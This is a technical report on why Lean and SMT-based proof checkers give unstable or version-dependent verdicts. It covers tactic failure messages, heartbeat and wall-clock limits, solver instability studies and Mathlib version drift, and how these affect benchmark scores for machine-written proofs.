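A tactic may fail because its method can't prove the goal, because it reached a limit of its own, or because Lean's budget ran out. Lean reports a different error for each, but the reward is always 0. Some typical messages appear in *Error message from omega* (Li, 2025), *Aesop internal error related to normalization* (Pranav cs22b015, 2025), and a copy of `aesop`'s test file on Hugging Face.

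| Cause | Tactic | Part of the message | Would a larger Lean budget help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The method can't prove the goal | `omega` | "omega could not prove the goal" | No |
| The method can't prove the goal | `aesop` | "failed to prove the goal after exhaustive search" | No |
| The tactic reached its own limit | `aesop` | "maximum number of rule applications (10) reached" | No |
| The tactic reached its own limit | `simp` inside `aesop` | "maximum number of steps exceeded" | No |
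| Lean's budget ran out | `simp` inside `aesop` | "maximum number of heartbeats (200000) has been reached" | Possibly |

The limit of 10 in the table was a setting for the test.

Only the last cause can produce what this report calls a false negative. If the method can't prove the goal, or if the tactic reaches its own limit, the text would fail no matter how much time Lean had, so it is not a correct proof.

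Li's example was 1 ≤ 2ⁿ. `omega` can't work with a variable exponent, so it replaced 2ⁿ with an unknown a and found nothing to rule out a = 0. It reported a possible counterexample, and Li at first thought the theorem was false. The message begins the same way when the goal really is false, as when Cicolini, in *omega tactic in lean*, asked `omega` to prove that two natural numbers below 10 add up to more than 20.

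The tactic `omega` can prove one goal and fail on a very similar one. Rahman (2025), in *Omega failing due to terms with power?*, found that it could prove a = a + 2ᵇ − 2ᵇ for natural numbers but not 2ᵃ = 2ᵃ + b − b. The error message showed that `omega` had allowed 2ᵃ to be negative. In a related case, Xu (2025), in *An edge case for (a - b : ℕ) in omega?*, made a proof succeed by adding one line showing that 2ⁿ is at least 1. A model that left out this line would receive a reward of 0 even without a timeout.

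`aesop` has different gaps, and one is that it can fail to find an object with a required property. Limperg and From tried it on 173 list lemmas. It proved 109 on its own and another 54 after a person set up an induction. Four of the remaining ten asked for an object with some property, and `aesop` couldn't find a suitable one. Violeta Hernández ran into the same difficulty in 2025. `aesop` gave up "after exhaustive search" on a statement about polynomials, but a similar goal in her own work succeeded once she supplied the number it needed.

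The messages do not always indicate the verdict. Gu (2025), in *question about aesop behavior*, was checking a proof when `aesop` warned that it had reached 200 rule applications. The proof was still valid. `aesop` had simplified some hypotheses before it stopped, and `omega` then finished the proof. A harness that rejected any output containing "maximum number" would have produced a false negative.

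When a tactic hits an internal limit, it can also look as if its method doesn't work on the problem. In a case discussed on the Lean forum, `omega` missed a hypothesis because a type-class search had exceeded its size limit. The sizes in the trace grew from 3 to 9, 21, 45 and 93 as the user added copies of the trivial condition 0 = 0.

Even programs running inside Lean can have trouble determining what caused a failure. In *isDefEq deterministic timeout*, a discussion begun by Gerbscheid (2023), Kyle Miller recommended a function that puts a heartbeat limit on part of a computation, but noted that it doesn't report whether the limit caused a failure. Limperg mentioned another function that could detect this, and called it "extremely hacky".

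### The cost of a failed search

A search can stop as soon as it finds a proof, but if its rules can't prove the goal, it has to continue until it has tried every alternative or hit a limit. After a search fails, `aesop` can by default apply up to 50 more safe rules to list the goals that remain.

Gerbscheid describes a case in which Lean compared two expressions that could match only if the natural numbers formed a ring, which they don't because they lack negatives. The comparison should have failed, but it ran out of heartbeats at the default limit. With a limit of 1 million heartbeats, Lean took almost a minute to return "false". Users could not tell from the error at the default limit that the comparison would fail if given more time.

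Failed rules also use up time in searches that succeed. In Limperg's Mathlib statistics, one rule about continuous functions failed all 25 times that `aesop` tried it. The average failure took 174 milliseconds, so this rule alone wasted more than four seconds.

Case splits in `omega` are an exception. A proof by cases needs a contradiction in every case, so a single case without one is enough to make the call fail. In the example with ten subtractions, success takes 2,047 attempts. If the goal were false, `omega` might fail after only 11, at the end of the first case it followed to the end.

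The budget a tactic uses before it fails matters most when a proof tries several tactics in turn. In Lean, `first | nlinarith | omega` runs `nlinarith` and moves on to `omega` only if `nlinarith` fails. The two tactics share a single command's budget.

Suppose `nlinarith` uses 150,000 heartbeats before it fails, and `omega` could then prove the goal with 60,000. The total of 210,000 exceeds the default limit, so Lean rejects the proof. If `omega` ran first, the proof would pass after 60,000 heartbeats. If `nlinarith` used the whole budget, `omega` would have no heartbeats left. Qian's test program showed that Lean may not even catch the timeout and try the next tactic.

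The order in which tactics are tried can make a large difference. In January 2024, Matthew Ballard measured a change to Mathlib that tried `omega` first and kept `linarith` as a fallback. Processor instructions fell by 69.8% for one file on category theory and by 46.3% for another. Across the library, the time spent running tactics fell by 7.8%.

Repeated calls to a tactic can exhaust the budget even if each call succeeds. In 2020, Donald Sebastian Leung traced a timeout in Lean 3 to the many uses of `omega` in a single theorem. A model that ends every small step with the same powerful tactic could cause timeouts for the same reason.

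## Why can the same proof pass on one run and fail on the next?

When a proof exceeds its heartbeat limit, Lean reports a "(deterministic) timeout". It is called deterministic because heartbeats count memory allocations, and that count should be the same on every run. But Lean users sometimes get a timeout that nobody else can reproduce.

Macbeth (2023) reports in *timeouts* that the Lean process crashed while she was editing a Mathlib file, with an error containing the words "(deterministic) timeout". Carneiro thought the timeout had occurred at a point where Lean had no code to handle it, and predicted that even Macbeth would be unlikely to see it again. She then got a timeout each time she opened the file. Morrison opened the same file from the same branch without trouble. Nobody in the discussion found the cause, although Buzzard wondered about Macbeth's editor settings. A harness on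 Macbeth's machine might have recorded the file's verdict as missing, while a harness on Morrison's recorded it as valid.

Heartbeat counts are only approximately repeatable. Other limits depend on running time or free memory, which can vary much more from run to run.

### Busy machines and reused workers

Under a wall-clock limit, a busy machine can change the verdict, as in the earlier example of a proof that takes 58 seconds on an idle machine and 63 on a busy one. The extra load doesn't add heartbeats, so it can't by itself push a proof over Lean's internal limit.

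Training harnesses are designed to keep their machines busy. When Milikic and colleagues collected their benchmark, they ran 64 Lean jobs at once on machines with 64 processor cores. Jobs on such a machine compete for access to memory, and a job that uses several threads may also compete for cores. A proof's checking time therefore depends partly on which other proofs are running. In a separate speed test with a 60-second limit, the group gave proofs that timed out a second attempt, which helps only if a proof might finish in time on the second try.

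Even without a time limit, a proof's verdict can change because it shares the machine's memory with other proofs. If several large proofs run at once, the machine may run out of memory and the operating system may kill one of the Lean processes. The proof that process was checking could pass an hour later when run alongside smaller ones.

The verdict can also depend on whether the worker is cold or reused. A cold worker has to load Mathlib before it can check anything, whereas a reused worker already has it in memory. This difference affects the verdict only if the harness counts loading time towards the limit. If it does, and loading takes 10 seconds (an invented figure), a proof that needs 54 seconds would pass on a reused worker and time out on a cold one. Since a harness may have to restart a worker after a crash or timeout, a proof's verdict could depend on the proof before it in the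 queue.

The benchmark pipeline also cached partial compilation results. If this lets Lean reuse its work on opening lines that two files share, the second file will finish sooner than if it were checked alone. This too affects the verdict only when the check takes close to the time limit.

### Parallel threads and a misleading counter

Lean has gradually moved more of its work into parallel threads. According to The Lean Language Reference, an early step was running the linters (checks for style and common mistakes) separately from the rest of elaboration. In April 2025, Kudryashov noticed that Mathlib's heartbeat counter no longer gave sensible results. He had replaced `aesop` with an explicit proof, but the reported number stayed the same. He suspected that the counter was missing work because Lean now elaborated theorems in threads.

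That September, the count for Stoll's lemma about number fields came out hundreds of times too low, which supported this explanation. Morrison then proposed a fix that turns off parallel elaboration while the counter runs.

The discussion was about a measuring tool, and nobody in it reported a verdict that changed between runs. The error could still mislead someone choosing a limit. If they based the limit on the false count for Stoll's lemma and Lean enforced it properly, the lemma would fail every time.

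Threads make running times less predictable because the operating system decides when each thread gets a processor core, so they can change a verdict under a wall-clock limit. They may also slightly change how much work Lean does.

### Identical code, 400 billion extra instructions

Lean's developers discussed this second effect in December 2025. In *Highly nondeterministic instruction count in radar?*, Murrills (2025) used Radar, a service that builds Mathlib and counts the instructions the processor executes, to measure two versions of the code with identical contents. One run used about 400 billion more instructions than the other, even though instruction counts should be less sensitive to a busy machine than times in seconds.

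Henrik Böving replied that this was normal. Lean runs many tasks concurrently, and some of its caches depend on memory addresses, so the count can vary even on the same hardware with nothing else running. A cache stores results so that Lean doesn't have to compute them again. If the cache looks up expressions by address, it may not find the stored result for an identical expression at a different address. Addresses can change from run to run, so the amount of repeated work can change too.

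The difference of 400 billion instructions is small, roughly 0.24% of the whole build. That estimate uses another measurement Buzzard cited in the same discussion, in which 13.8 trillion instructions amounted to 8.2%, which implies a total of about 168 trillion. Joscha Mennicken, who adjusted Radar's settings afterwards, found no single file responsible. Eric Wieser asked whether switching off parallel elaboration would help, and Böving answered, "To a degree sure."

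Heartbeats count memory allocations, and repeated work usually allocates memory, so the heartbeat count probably varies along with the instruction count. If it varied by 0.24%, a proof that uses about 200,000 heartbeats would shift by about 480. Only a proof very close to the limit could then change from valid to invalid. Individual proofs might vary by more than this, because differences partly cancel out over a whole library.

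Mathlib's `count_heartbeats!` command measures this variation by running a tactic or a command ten times and reporting the minimum, maximum and standard deviation. The documentation's example defines a constant as 37 and gives a minimum of 7 heartbeats, a maximum of 8 and a standard deviation of 14%. The percentage looks large only because the definition is so small. All ten runs take place inside one Lean process, so they can't measure differences between machines or between fresh and reused workers.

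A difference of one heartbeat can make a test fail if the test requires an exact number. Reichert (2025), in *mathlib test build fails (8 instead of 7 heartbeats)*, reported that a Mathlib test failed for this reason after he made an apparently unrelated change to Lean. However, the failure occurred on the changed version of Lean, not on a repeat run of the old one.

Caches can also affect the answer if they ignore something the answer depends on. The Lean release notes list a correction to the caches for `whnf` and `isDefEq`, which now account for all relevant configuration flags. Before that, Lean could presumably have reused an answer computed under different settings. Such reuse would make a verdict unstable only if the cache held different results on different runs.

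### A solver with its own time limit

The tactic `bv_decide` has its own time limit, set in seconds, that applies within the proof. It proves statements about true/false values and bit vectors, which are binary numbers of fixed length, such as 64-bit integers. `bv_decide` translates the goal into a logical formula and passes it to CaDiCaL, a SAT solver, which searches for values that make the formula true. If no such values exist, CaDiCaL returns a certificate showing this, and Lean checks the certificate.

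Lean's `bv_decide` tactic runs a solver as a separate process until it finishes, the user cancels it or time runs out. The `timeout` setting in *Std.Tactic.BVDecide.Syntax* is in seconds, and a description of the tactic's options gives a default of 10. A search that takes 9 seconds on an idle machine may take 11 on a busy one. `bv_decide` would then fail, and the harness could judge the proof invalid even if it had plenty of its own time left.

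`bv_decide` has its own time limit, so a proof that uses it can have enough time on one run and too little on the next. `aesop` has a limit of 200 rule applications, which is the same on every machine, so a proof that exceeds it fails consistently. Raising the heartbeat limit or the harness's limit would not help in either case.

Two machines could also use different solvers. Lean normally uses the copy of CaDiCaL that comes with it, but if it can't find that copy, it looks for one elsewhere on the computer. The `bv_check` tactic removes this source of variation by reading a stored certificate from disk instead of running a solver, but a model writing a new proof has no certificate to use.

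Isabelle, another proof assistant, has had a similar problem. A proof failed during an automated build in July 2025, but Paulson (2025), in *SMT reconstruction failures*, reported no failure when he ran the same session on his own machine. One developer found that setting the time limit for one stage of an automatic tactic to 0 helped. In the same discussion, Blanchette (2025) suggested disabling or greatly raising the limit but wondered whether this might have side effects. The code might try one method for a fixed number of seconds and then switch to another, in which case a longer limit could delay the method that works or keep it from running.

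### Four disagreements in 2,004 programs

Milikic and colleagues reran Lean on 2,004 programs from their benchmark, half labelled valid and half invalid, to record its feedback. The new verdicts differed from the stored labels in four cases, or 0.2%.

The new runs used a different tool, LeanInteract, and the group had reformatted some of the source text, for example by moving a one-line proof onto a line of its own. The original harness also checked that each program proved the right theorem. Any of these differences might explain the four cases, so they do not establish a rate of unstable verdicts. The paper does not report whether the labels changed from valid to invalid or the other way round.

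The true rate could also be higher. The comparison left out new runs that returned no verdict, and the benchmark had already excluded programs that timed out when the group first checked them, so a proof close to the time limit is less likely to appear in the comparison than an easy one. The group did not measure instability directly by repeating the same check with the same tool and settings.

### The chance of passing near a 60-second limit

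A small calculation shows what instability could mean for one proof. Suppose the harness allows 60 seconds and the checking time follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The chance p of passing on one run is

$$p = \Phi\left(\frac{60-\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies less than z standard deviations above its mean. If the proof takes 62 seconds on average with a standard deviation of 4, then p = Φ(−0.5), which is about 0.31. The proof passes on 31% of runs.

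Now suppose the harness checks it twice and accepts it if either run succeeds. If the runs are independent, the chance of acceptance is

$$1-(1-p)^2 = 1-0.69^2 \approx 0.52$$

The chance that the two runs give different verdicts is 2p(1 − p), or 43%. The table shows this chance for other average times, with the same standard deviation of 4 seconds.

| Average checking time | Passes on one run | Passes on at least one of two | The two runs disagree |
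|---|---|---|---|
| 52 s | 97.7% | 99.9% | 4.4% |
| 56 s | 84.1% | 97.5% | 26.7% |
| 60 s | 50.0% | 75.0% | 50.0% |
| 62 s | 30.9% | 52.2% | 42.7% |
| 64 s | 15.9% | 29.2% | 26.7% |
| 68 s | 2.3% | 4.5% | 4.4% |

Under these assumptions, proofs that take between 52 and 68 seconds on average have noticeably unstable verdicts, while a proof that averages 30 or 120 seconds gets the same verdict almost every time. The overall rate of instability therefore depends on how many proofs have average times close to the limit.

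The standard deviation of 4 seconds is an assumption. Piotrowski (2025), in *measuring proof efficiency*, found "substantial variance across runs" in Lean's profiler times but gave no figure. The assumption that the two runs are independent is also doubtful. If the machine is still overloaded when the second run starts, that run will probably be slow too, and the chance of passing at least once will be closer to 31% than to 52%.

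### Checkers that leave the proof to a solver

Researchers have studied instability much more thoroughly in tools for verifying software. Dafny, Verus and F⋆ let a programmer state what a program should do and then try to prove that it does. They translate each claim into a logical query and pass it to an SMT solver, which combines the kind of search CaDiCaL does with reasoning about arithmetic and other subjects. Most of these tools use Z3.

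*Sundance* (Shah, Jones and colleagues, 2026) gives a Verus example in which a short loop finds an upper bound for a list of integers. Verus has to prove that each pass through the loop preserves a certain property. The query for this step is about 6,000 lines long, mostly because Verus includes a large set of background facts. The solver checks whether the property could fail, and the step is proved if the solver shows that this is impossible.

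The solver has to choose which facts to use and in what order, and small details of the query can affect these choices. Zhou, Bosamiya and colleagues (2023), in *Mariposa*, measured the effect on 17,043 queries from six finished projects. For each query, they made 60 variants by shuffling its assertions, 60 by renaming its symbols and 60 by changing the solver's random seed. None of these changes affects what the query means. The solver had 60 seconds for each variant.

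A query counted as stable if the solver could prove at least 95% of its variants and as unsolvable if it could prove fewer than 5%. Queries in between counted as unstable, as did those whose classification differed across the three kinds of change. The experiments used statistical tests to guard against chance results. They covered over three million variants and took 578 days of processor time.

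With the newest version of Z3 they tested, released in January 2023, 2.6% of the queries were unstable. The rate differed widely between projects.

| Project | Tool | Queries | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Komodo, security software | Dafny | 2,054 | 5.0% |
| Komodo, partial reimplementation | Serval | 773 | 0.5% |
| VeriBetrKV, data storage | Dafny | 5,325 | 2.9% |
| VeriBetrKV, revised version | Dafny with linear types | 5,600 | 3.1% |
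| DICE⋆, secure start-up protocol | F⋆ | 1,536 | 0.8% |
| vWasm, compiler | F⋆ | 1,755 | 0.2% |

The developers of vWasm had worked by hand to make their queries stable. Among other measures, they switched off the solver's nonlinear arithmetic and limited the number of background facts.

These percentages mostly measure brittleness, because shuffling and renaming change the text of the query instead of rerunning the same text. Changing the random seed is closer to a repeat run, and it revealed less instability. Of the unstable queries in the Dafny version of Komodo, 36.9% were detected only by shuffling and 3.9% only by changing the seed.

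The time limit explains little of this instability. *Mariposa* did not label a query unstable if its successful variants averaged 48 seconds or more, because the others might have failed only because the limit was too short. This rule removes many cases like the 62-second proof above. When Zhou and colleagues raised the limit to 150 seconds for two of the projects, fewer queries were unsolvable, but the unstable share stayed about the same. A different order can lead the solver into a search that takes many times as long, so a few more seconds rarely help.

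They set time limits in seconds even though solvers have resource limits similar to Lean's heartbeats. These resource limits often count only part of the work, and the count can change between solver versions.

In *Context Pruning for More Robust SMT-based Program Verification*, Zhou, Bosamiya and colleagues attribute 78% of the instability to facts in the queries that the proof doesn't need. The order in which a solver handles alternatives also affects stability. In *Mariposa*, 285 queries became unstable between two versions of Z3, and two small changes to the ordering of "or" statements accounted for 192 of them.

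Verus appears to be more stable. *Tunable Automation in Automated Program Verification* (2025) applied the *Mariposa* method to the original code of two Verus projects and found that none of the 363 queries in one project and 5 of the 1,472 in the other were unstable. The number rose to 21, or 1.4%, in a reduced version of the second project.

Evans, Hansen and Shorter (2026), in *Quantifying SMT Solver Instability for Formal Verification*, measured how much solving times vary by running about 60,000 shuffled queries through Z3 and another solver, cvc5, with a 20-minute limit. Depending on the solver and the source of the queries, 0–9% of randomly chosen queries were unstable, compared with 1–29% of queries chosen because at least one solver had timed out on them. Their definition of instability differs from that in *Mariposa*, so the two papers' rates aren't directly comparable. Among queries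 that never timed out, solving times for the harder ones also tended to vary more relative to their average.

Evans and colleagues measured spread as the standard deviation divided by the mean. It averaged 22% for Z3 on random queries from one type of program checker, compared with about 6% for the 62-second proof in the earlier calculation. If Lean's checking times had the same 22% spread, a proof that averaged 75 seconds would pass 18% of its runs under a 60-second limit. With a standard deviation of 4 seconds, it would pass fewer than one run in 10,000. But Evans and colleagues measured variation between reordered queries, so repeat runs of one Lean proof probably vary less.

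Cebeci, Bjørner and colleagues suggest in *A Conjecture Regarding SMT Instability* that solver instability often comes from engineering problems that solver developers could fix, whereas earlier work often assumed it was a basic theoretical limitation. The two ordering changes in Z3 fit this view, since Z3's developers independently traced a drop in F⋆'s success rate to them and merged a fix.

The published rates may also be too low for unfinished proofs. Shah and colleagues expected Z3 to solve nearly all their queries because the projects' developers had already used it to verify them. Zhou and colleagues also studied finished code and note that developers usually repair the most troublesome proofs during development. The proofs a language model writes during training have not had these repairs.

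## Why does a proof that passed under one library version fail under another?

A new version of Lean or Mathlib can change the verdict even on a proof that finishes in two seconds, and rechecking it under the new version gives the same answer every time. A busy machine changes the verdict only on proofs that run close to a limit.

Lean 4 had its first stable release on 8 September 2023 (Ammanamanchi and colleagues), and version 4.15.0 followed on 4 January 2025 (Milikic and colleagues). That is about one minor version a month, and Mathlib changes daily between releases. *Lean Refactor* (Lu, Kong and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system that rewrites Lean proofs to make them shorter or faster, describes Lean and Mathlib together as changing nearly weekly.

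Each version of Mathlib works with one Lean version, which a file in the library specifies, so upgrading Lean means upgrading Mathlib too. A comparison between "Lean 4.9" and "Lean 4.19" therefore measures the combined effect of both upgrades and can't show which one broke a proof.

### Names, arguments and definitions

The simplest kind of drift is a new name for an old lemma. This proof shows that x / 2 is at most 3 if x is at most 6:

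```lean
example (x : ℝ) (h : x ≤ 6) : x / 2 ≤ 3 := by
  rw [div_le_iff (by norm_num : (0 : ℝ) < 2)]
  linarith
```

The lemma `div_le_iff` states that, for positive c, a / c ≤ b holds exactly when a ≤ b · c. The `rw` line uses it to turn the goal into x ≤ 3 · 2, which `linarith` then proves. Mathlib has since replaced this lemma with a more general one, `div_le_iff₀`, so the `rw` line needs the added `₀`, though the mathematical argument is the same.

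After a rename, Mathlib's maintainers normally keep the old name as a deprecated alias for some months. During that time, a proof that uses the old name still passes, with a warning that a harness that checks only for errors will ignore. The proof fails once they delete the alias. A test across two neighbouring versions can therefore miss a break that appears a few versions later.

A lemma can also keep its name but take different arguments. Here is an invented lemma and a proof that uses it:

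```lean
theorem half_le {x : ℝ} (y : ℝ) (h : x ≤ 2 * y) : x / 2 ≤ y := by
  linarith

example (x : ℝ) (h : x ≤ 2 * 3) : x / 2 ≤ 3 := half_le 3 h
```

The round brackets around `y : ℝ` mean that the caller must supply y, so the last line says `half_le 3 h`. But Lean could work out y from the hypothesis `h`, so a maintainer might tidy the lemma by moving y into curly brackets. The correct call would then be `half_le h`. The old call would produce an error because it has the number 3 where the lemma now requires a proof of an inequality.

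Changes to definitions affect proofs that depend on how the library phrases a concept. Mathlib defines `Even n` to mean that n = r + r for some r, so this proof works:

```lean
example (k : ℤ) : Even (k + k) := ⟨k, rfl⟩
```

Mathlib defines `Even n` to mean that n = r + r for some r. A proof that k + k is even for any integer k can give k as the value of r and use `rfl` to confirm that both sides of k + k = k + k are the same. If Mathlib defined `Even n` using n = 2 · r instead, `rfl` would have to establish k + k = 2 · k by computation alone, which it can't do for an unknown integer k. A proof that cited a library lemma about even numbers would probably survive the change, because the maintainers would have to repair that lemma.

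### Tactics that leave a different goal

A tactic can leave different goals under a different library version, and the next line of the proof may depend on the original goals. For example, `simp` rewrites with every lemma the library has marked for it, so its behaviour can change whenever someone marks or unmarks a lemma.

```lean
example (x : ℝ) (h : 0 < x) : x / x + 0 = 1 := by
  simp
  exact div_self h.ne'
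```

The last line proves x / x = 1, so it works only if `simp` removes the zero and stops there. If the library gained a `simp` lemma that rewrites x / x = 1 as x ≠ 0, `simp` would leave x ≠ 0 as the goal and the last line would fail. The proof would also fail if `simp` became able to prove the whole goal, because Lean reports an error when a tactic has no goal to work on. Writing `simp only [add_zero]` avoids both problems by limiting `simp` to the one lemma the proof needs.

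Some machine-written proofs are partly protected against changes in what a tactic can prove. *ProofOptimizer* (Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) includes several proofs by Goedel-Prover-V2, an openly available prover, and one contains the step `rw [h₀] <;> norm_num <;> rfl`. The symbol `<;>` runs the next tactic on every goal the previous one leaves, and skips it if there are none. The step therefore passes whether or not `rw` already completes the calculation. It fails if the three tactics together become too weak to complete it.

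The same prover's solution to a 1993 Putnam competition problem is more vulnerable to library changes. It calls `field_simp` to clear denominators, then `nlinarith` to prove the goal from the resulting equation. If a later version of `field_simp` cancels a factor or moves a term to the other side, `nlinarith` will multiply different expressions together and may not find a proof. Lean would then report the error at `nlinarith`, even if `nlinarith` had not changed.

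### More work for the same proof

A proof can also fail even if no names, arguments or goals change, because Lean needs more heartbeats to check it under the new version. A new `simp` lemma gives `simp` another lemma to try, and a new type-class instance can lengthen the search for instances. If a proof used 190,000 heartbeats under the default limit of 200,000, a 6% increase would take it to 201,400, and Lean would reject it.

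Morrison advises doubling the default limit until a proof fits, instead of setting the limit as low as possible. This is meant to leave room for a proof to need more heartbeats under another library version, but the amount of room varies. A proof that needs 210,000 heartbeats and one that needs 390,000 both get a limit of 400,000, but the first proof's count can rise by 90% before it times out and the second's by less than 3%.

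Proofs of harder problems leave less room under the heartbeat limit. The original machine-written proofs that Lu and colleagues measured used an average of 36,300 heartbeats for miniF2F and 221,000 for PutnamBench, a benchmark of problems from the undergraduate Putnam competition. The PutnamBench average is above the default limit for a single command.

Short proofs are not necessarily safer from library changes than long ones. Lu and colleagues compare two proofs of a miniF2F problem about four whole numbers whose product is 8!. The short one shows that one of the numbers, b, is at most 525, then runs `simp_all` and `nlinarith` on every possible value of b. The other has more than 130 lines of explicit arithmetic, but Lean checks it over 20 times faster. If a new version made each case slightly slower, the short proof would accumulate hundreds of small delays.

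### Changes that break the harness

The program that runs Lean is also written for a particular version. Qian's test program, for example, stopped catching heartbeat timeouts between Lean 4.13.0 and 4.14.0. Suppose such a program had 1,000 proofs to check and the 400th timed out. Under the old version, only that proof would fail because of the timeout, but under the new one the program might stop there, leaving the remaining 600 unchecked and without verdicts.

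A version change could also affect checks on the theorem statement, such as the comparison of printed forms that Milikic and colleagues use. If a harness stored the expected text under an older version of Lean and a later version printed the same proposition differently, the comparison would reject every proof of that theorem. Milikic and colleagues' pipeline avoids this because it uses a single version throughout.

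An upgrade can lower scores even when every proof is still correct and compatible with the new version. A sudden drop across unrelated problems may come from the harness, while repeated errors about the same missing lemma suggest a change in the library.

### Rechecking 23,092 attempts

Milikic and colleagues checked 23,092 proof attempts by another prover, Pythagoras-Prover-4B, under both Lean 4.9.0-rc1 (a pre-release version) and Lean 4.15.0. The verdicts agreed in 98.9% of cases. Of the 259 verdicts that changed under the later version, 247 went from valid to invalid and 12 from invalid to valid.

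The 98.9% agreement rate covers all attempts, and most of this prover's attempts are wrong. An attempt with a mathematical mistake usually fails under both versions, which counts as agreement. The share of correct proofs lost depends on how many attempts were valid to begin with. In the group's benchmark, 32.8% of this prover's outputs were valid under 4.15.0. If the same share applied here, about 7,570 attempts passed under the new version and 7,810 under the old one. The 247 losses would then be about 3% of the proofs that passed under the old version, nearly three times the share of all verdicts that changed.

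Some of the verdicts might have changed without an upgrade. In the group's single-version rerun, 0.2% of verdicts disagreed, which would correspond to about 46 changes here, although that rerun also used a different tool. Instability alone seems unlikely to have produced 247 changes in one direction and 12 in the other.

The comparison may also miss some effects of drift. If the version test excluded timeouts, as the group's benchmark did, it would not have counted proofs that timed out only under the new version.

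### Ten points on miniF2F

Gu and colleagues found a much larger effect on benchmark scores when they tested the 32-billion-parameter version of Goedel-Prover-V2 with the Mathlib versions that accompany Lean 4.9 and Lean 4.19. Its pass@64 score on miniF2F was 90% with the older Mathlib and 80% with the newer one. On PutnamBench, with 184 attempts per problem, the number of problems it solved fell from 86 to 75.

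The paper gives no unit for the PutnamBench figures, but they are almost certainly numbers of problems solved. Gu and colleagues built their data set by keeping the shortest passing proof of each problem under 4.19, and it contains exactly 75 PutnamBench proofs. It also contains 194 miniF2F proofs, or 79.5% of the 244 problems in miniF2F's test set, which matches the 80% figure.

The direction of the drop makes sense, since Goedel-Prover-V2 was built around Lean 4.9, as Milikic and colleagues note. The size of the drop is more surprising, because under pass@64 a problem is lost from the score only if all of its accepted proofs fail under the new version.

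### How 2% of verdicts can cost ten points

Suppose a benchmark has 100 problems and a model makes 64 attempts at each. Under the old library version, Lean accepts 60 attempts on each of 80 easy problems, 4 on each of 10 hard problems, and none on the remaining 10. Under the new version, Lean rejects 2% of the previously accepted proofs of easy problems and all of those of hard ones.

| Problems | Accepted proofs, old version | Proofs that break | Problems lost |
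|---|---|---|---|
| 80 easy | 4,800 | 96 | 0 |
| 10 hard | 40 | 40 | 10 |
| 10 unsolved | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All 100 | 4,840 | 136 | 10 |

Only 136 of the 6,400 verdicts change, so 97.9% agree, but pass@64 falls from 90% to 80%. The easy problems supply nearly all the accepted proofs, but they don't contribute to this drop because each still has dozens of proofs that pass.

The result depends on the breaks being concentrated. If the same 136 breaks were spread at random over the 4,840 accepted proofs, each proof would have a 2.8% chance of failing. A hard problem with 4 accepted proofs would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of losing all of them, and the score would hardly change.

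Failures after a library change could plausibly cluster on particular problems, especially hard ones. Attempts at the same problem come from the same model and may all rely on the same lemma or tactic. Hard problems also tend to need longer proofs, which have more places to break. If every step had a 0.1% chance of breaking, a 30-step proof would survive 97% of the time and a 300-step proof 74% of the time.

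The two findings can both be true, but they may describe different effects. The studies used different provers, and Gu and colleagues compared versions about ten minor releases apart, while Milikic and colleagues' versions were about six apart. Milikic and colleagues rechecked identical texts. Gu and colleagues don't say whether they did the same or drew new samples for each version, nor what time limits they used. If the limits or machines differed, part of the ten-point drop could come from timeouts.

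### From version 4.19 to version 4.29

Lu and colleagues took the 194 miniF2F proofs and 75 PutnamBench proofs that Gu and colleagues had published and compiled them unchanged under each Lean release after 4.19.0, up to 4.29.0. All of the proofs had passed under 4.19.0. Goedel-Prover-V2 wrote them, although an appendix to the paper calls them human-written.

They ran the same test on two sets of shortened proofs of the same theorems, one from ProofOptimizer and one from Lean Refactor. The table shows how many proofs still passed.

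| Version | miniF2F: original | miniF2F: ProofOptimizer | miniF2F: Lean Refactor | PutnamBench: original | PutnamBench: ProofOptimizer | PutnamBench: Lean Refactor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.21.0 | 194 | 194 | 193 | 71 | 70 | 69 |
| 4.22.0 | 187 | 188 | 189 | 64 | 63 | 64 |
| 4.23.0 | 151 | 170 | 175 | 61 | 50 | 51 |
| 4.25.0 | 141 | 162 | 168 | 58 | 48 | 49 |
| 4.27.0 | 140 | 162 | 167 | 53 | 45 | 45 |
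| 4.29.0 | 140 | 161 | 166 | 52 | 42 | 43 |

By version 4.29.0, 28% of the original miniF2F proofs and 31% of the original PutnamBench proofs had stopped working. All of these proofs were correct at the start, so these are the most direct figures available for how quickly accepted proofs go out of date. They are not benchmark scores, because the test includes only one proof per problem, and another of the model's attempts might still have worked.

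Most of the miniF2F losses came with version 4.23.0, which broke 36 of the 187 proofs still working, or 19%. The three minor versions before it had together broken only 7. Lu and colleagues don't identify the change responsible. Milikic and colleagues' estimated loss is much smaller, perhaps partly because their comparison covered versions that broke few proofs, as happened from 4.19 to 4.22, when less than 4% of the miniF2F proofs failed.

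On PutnamBench, however, the same release broke only 3 of the original proofs but 13 from each shortened set. By the end, the shortened proofs had survived better than the originals on miniF2F but worse on PutnamBench. Lu and colleagues conclude that the effect of shortening depends on the problems in the benchmark.

Shortening a proof so that it cites fewer library results does not ensure that it will pass under a different library version. Lean Refactor reduced the number of outside results used in 51% of the miniF2F proofs and 64% of the PutnamBench proofs, but its PutnamBench proofs passed under a different version less often than the originals. A short proof may replace several explicit steps with one call to a powerful tactic, and then depend on that tactic behaving as before.

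Nobody seems to have made a comparable measurement for research mathematics. Lu and colleagues left research projects out of their version tests because each one is tied to a particular version, and changing it breaks the project before anyone can test its proofs. Library changes probably affect research proofs more, because these proofs rely on more existing results. Proofs in the four research projects they examined used 35 to 41 library or project results on average, compared with about 3 for miniF2F and 11 for PutnamBench.

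### Statements and competing benchmark copies

A theorem statement usually mentions fewer library objects than its proof does. *DRIFT* (Zhang, Borchert and colleagues, 2025), a study of translating ordinary mathematical statements into Lean, reports that statements in miniF2F's test set depend on an average of 0.43 Mathlib objects, mostly because olympiad problems need little beyond numbers and arithmetic. These statements therefore contain few names that a library change could remove. ProofNet's undergraduate problems depend on an average of 3.39 objects, so their statements are more exposed to such changes.

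When a statement does change, the new one may compile and still invalidate old proofs. Ammanamanchi and colleagues give the example of a ProofNet exercise about writing a closed set as the union of a perfect set and a countable one. Mathlib had no predicate for perfect sets when ProofNet first appeared, so the original exercise wrote out the condition in full, as a closed set that equals its set of cluster points. A later edition, ProofNet#, uses Mathlib's newer predicate `Perfect`.

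In Lean, a proof of the first statement does not prove the second until someone also proves that the two conditions are equivalent, although a mathematician would treat the two versions as interchangeable. With the newer version, a prover can also use all of Mathlib's lemmas about `Perfect`, so the exercise may be easier or harder depending on the version.

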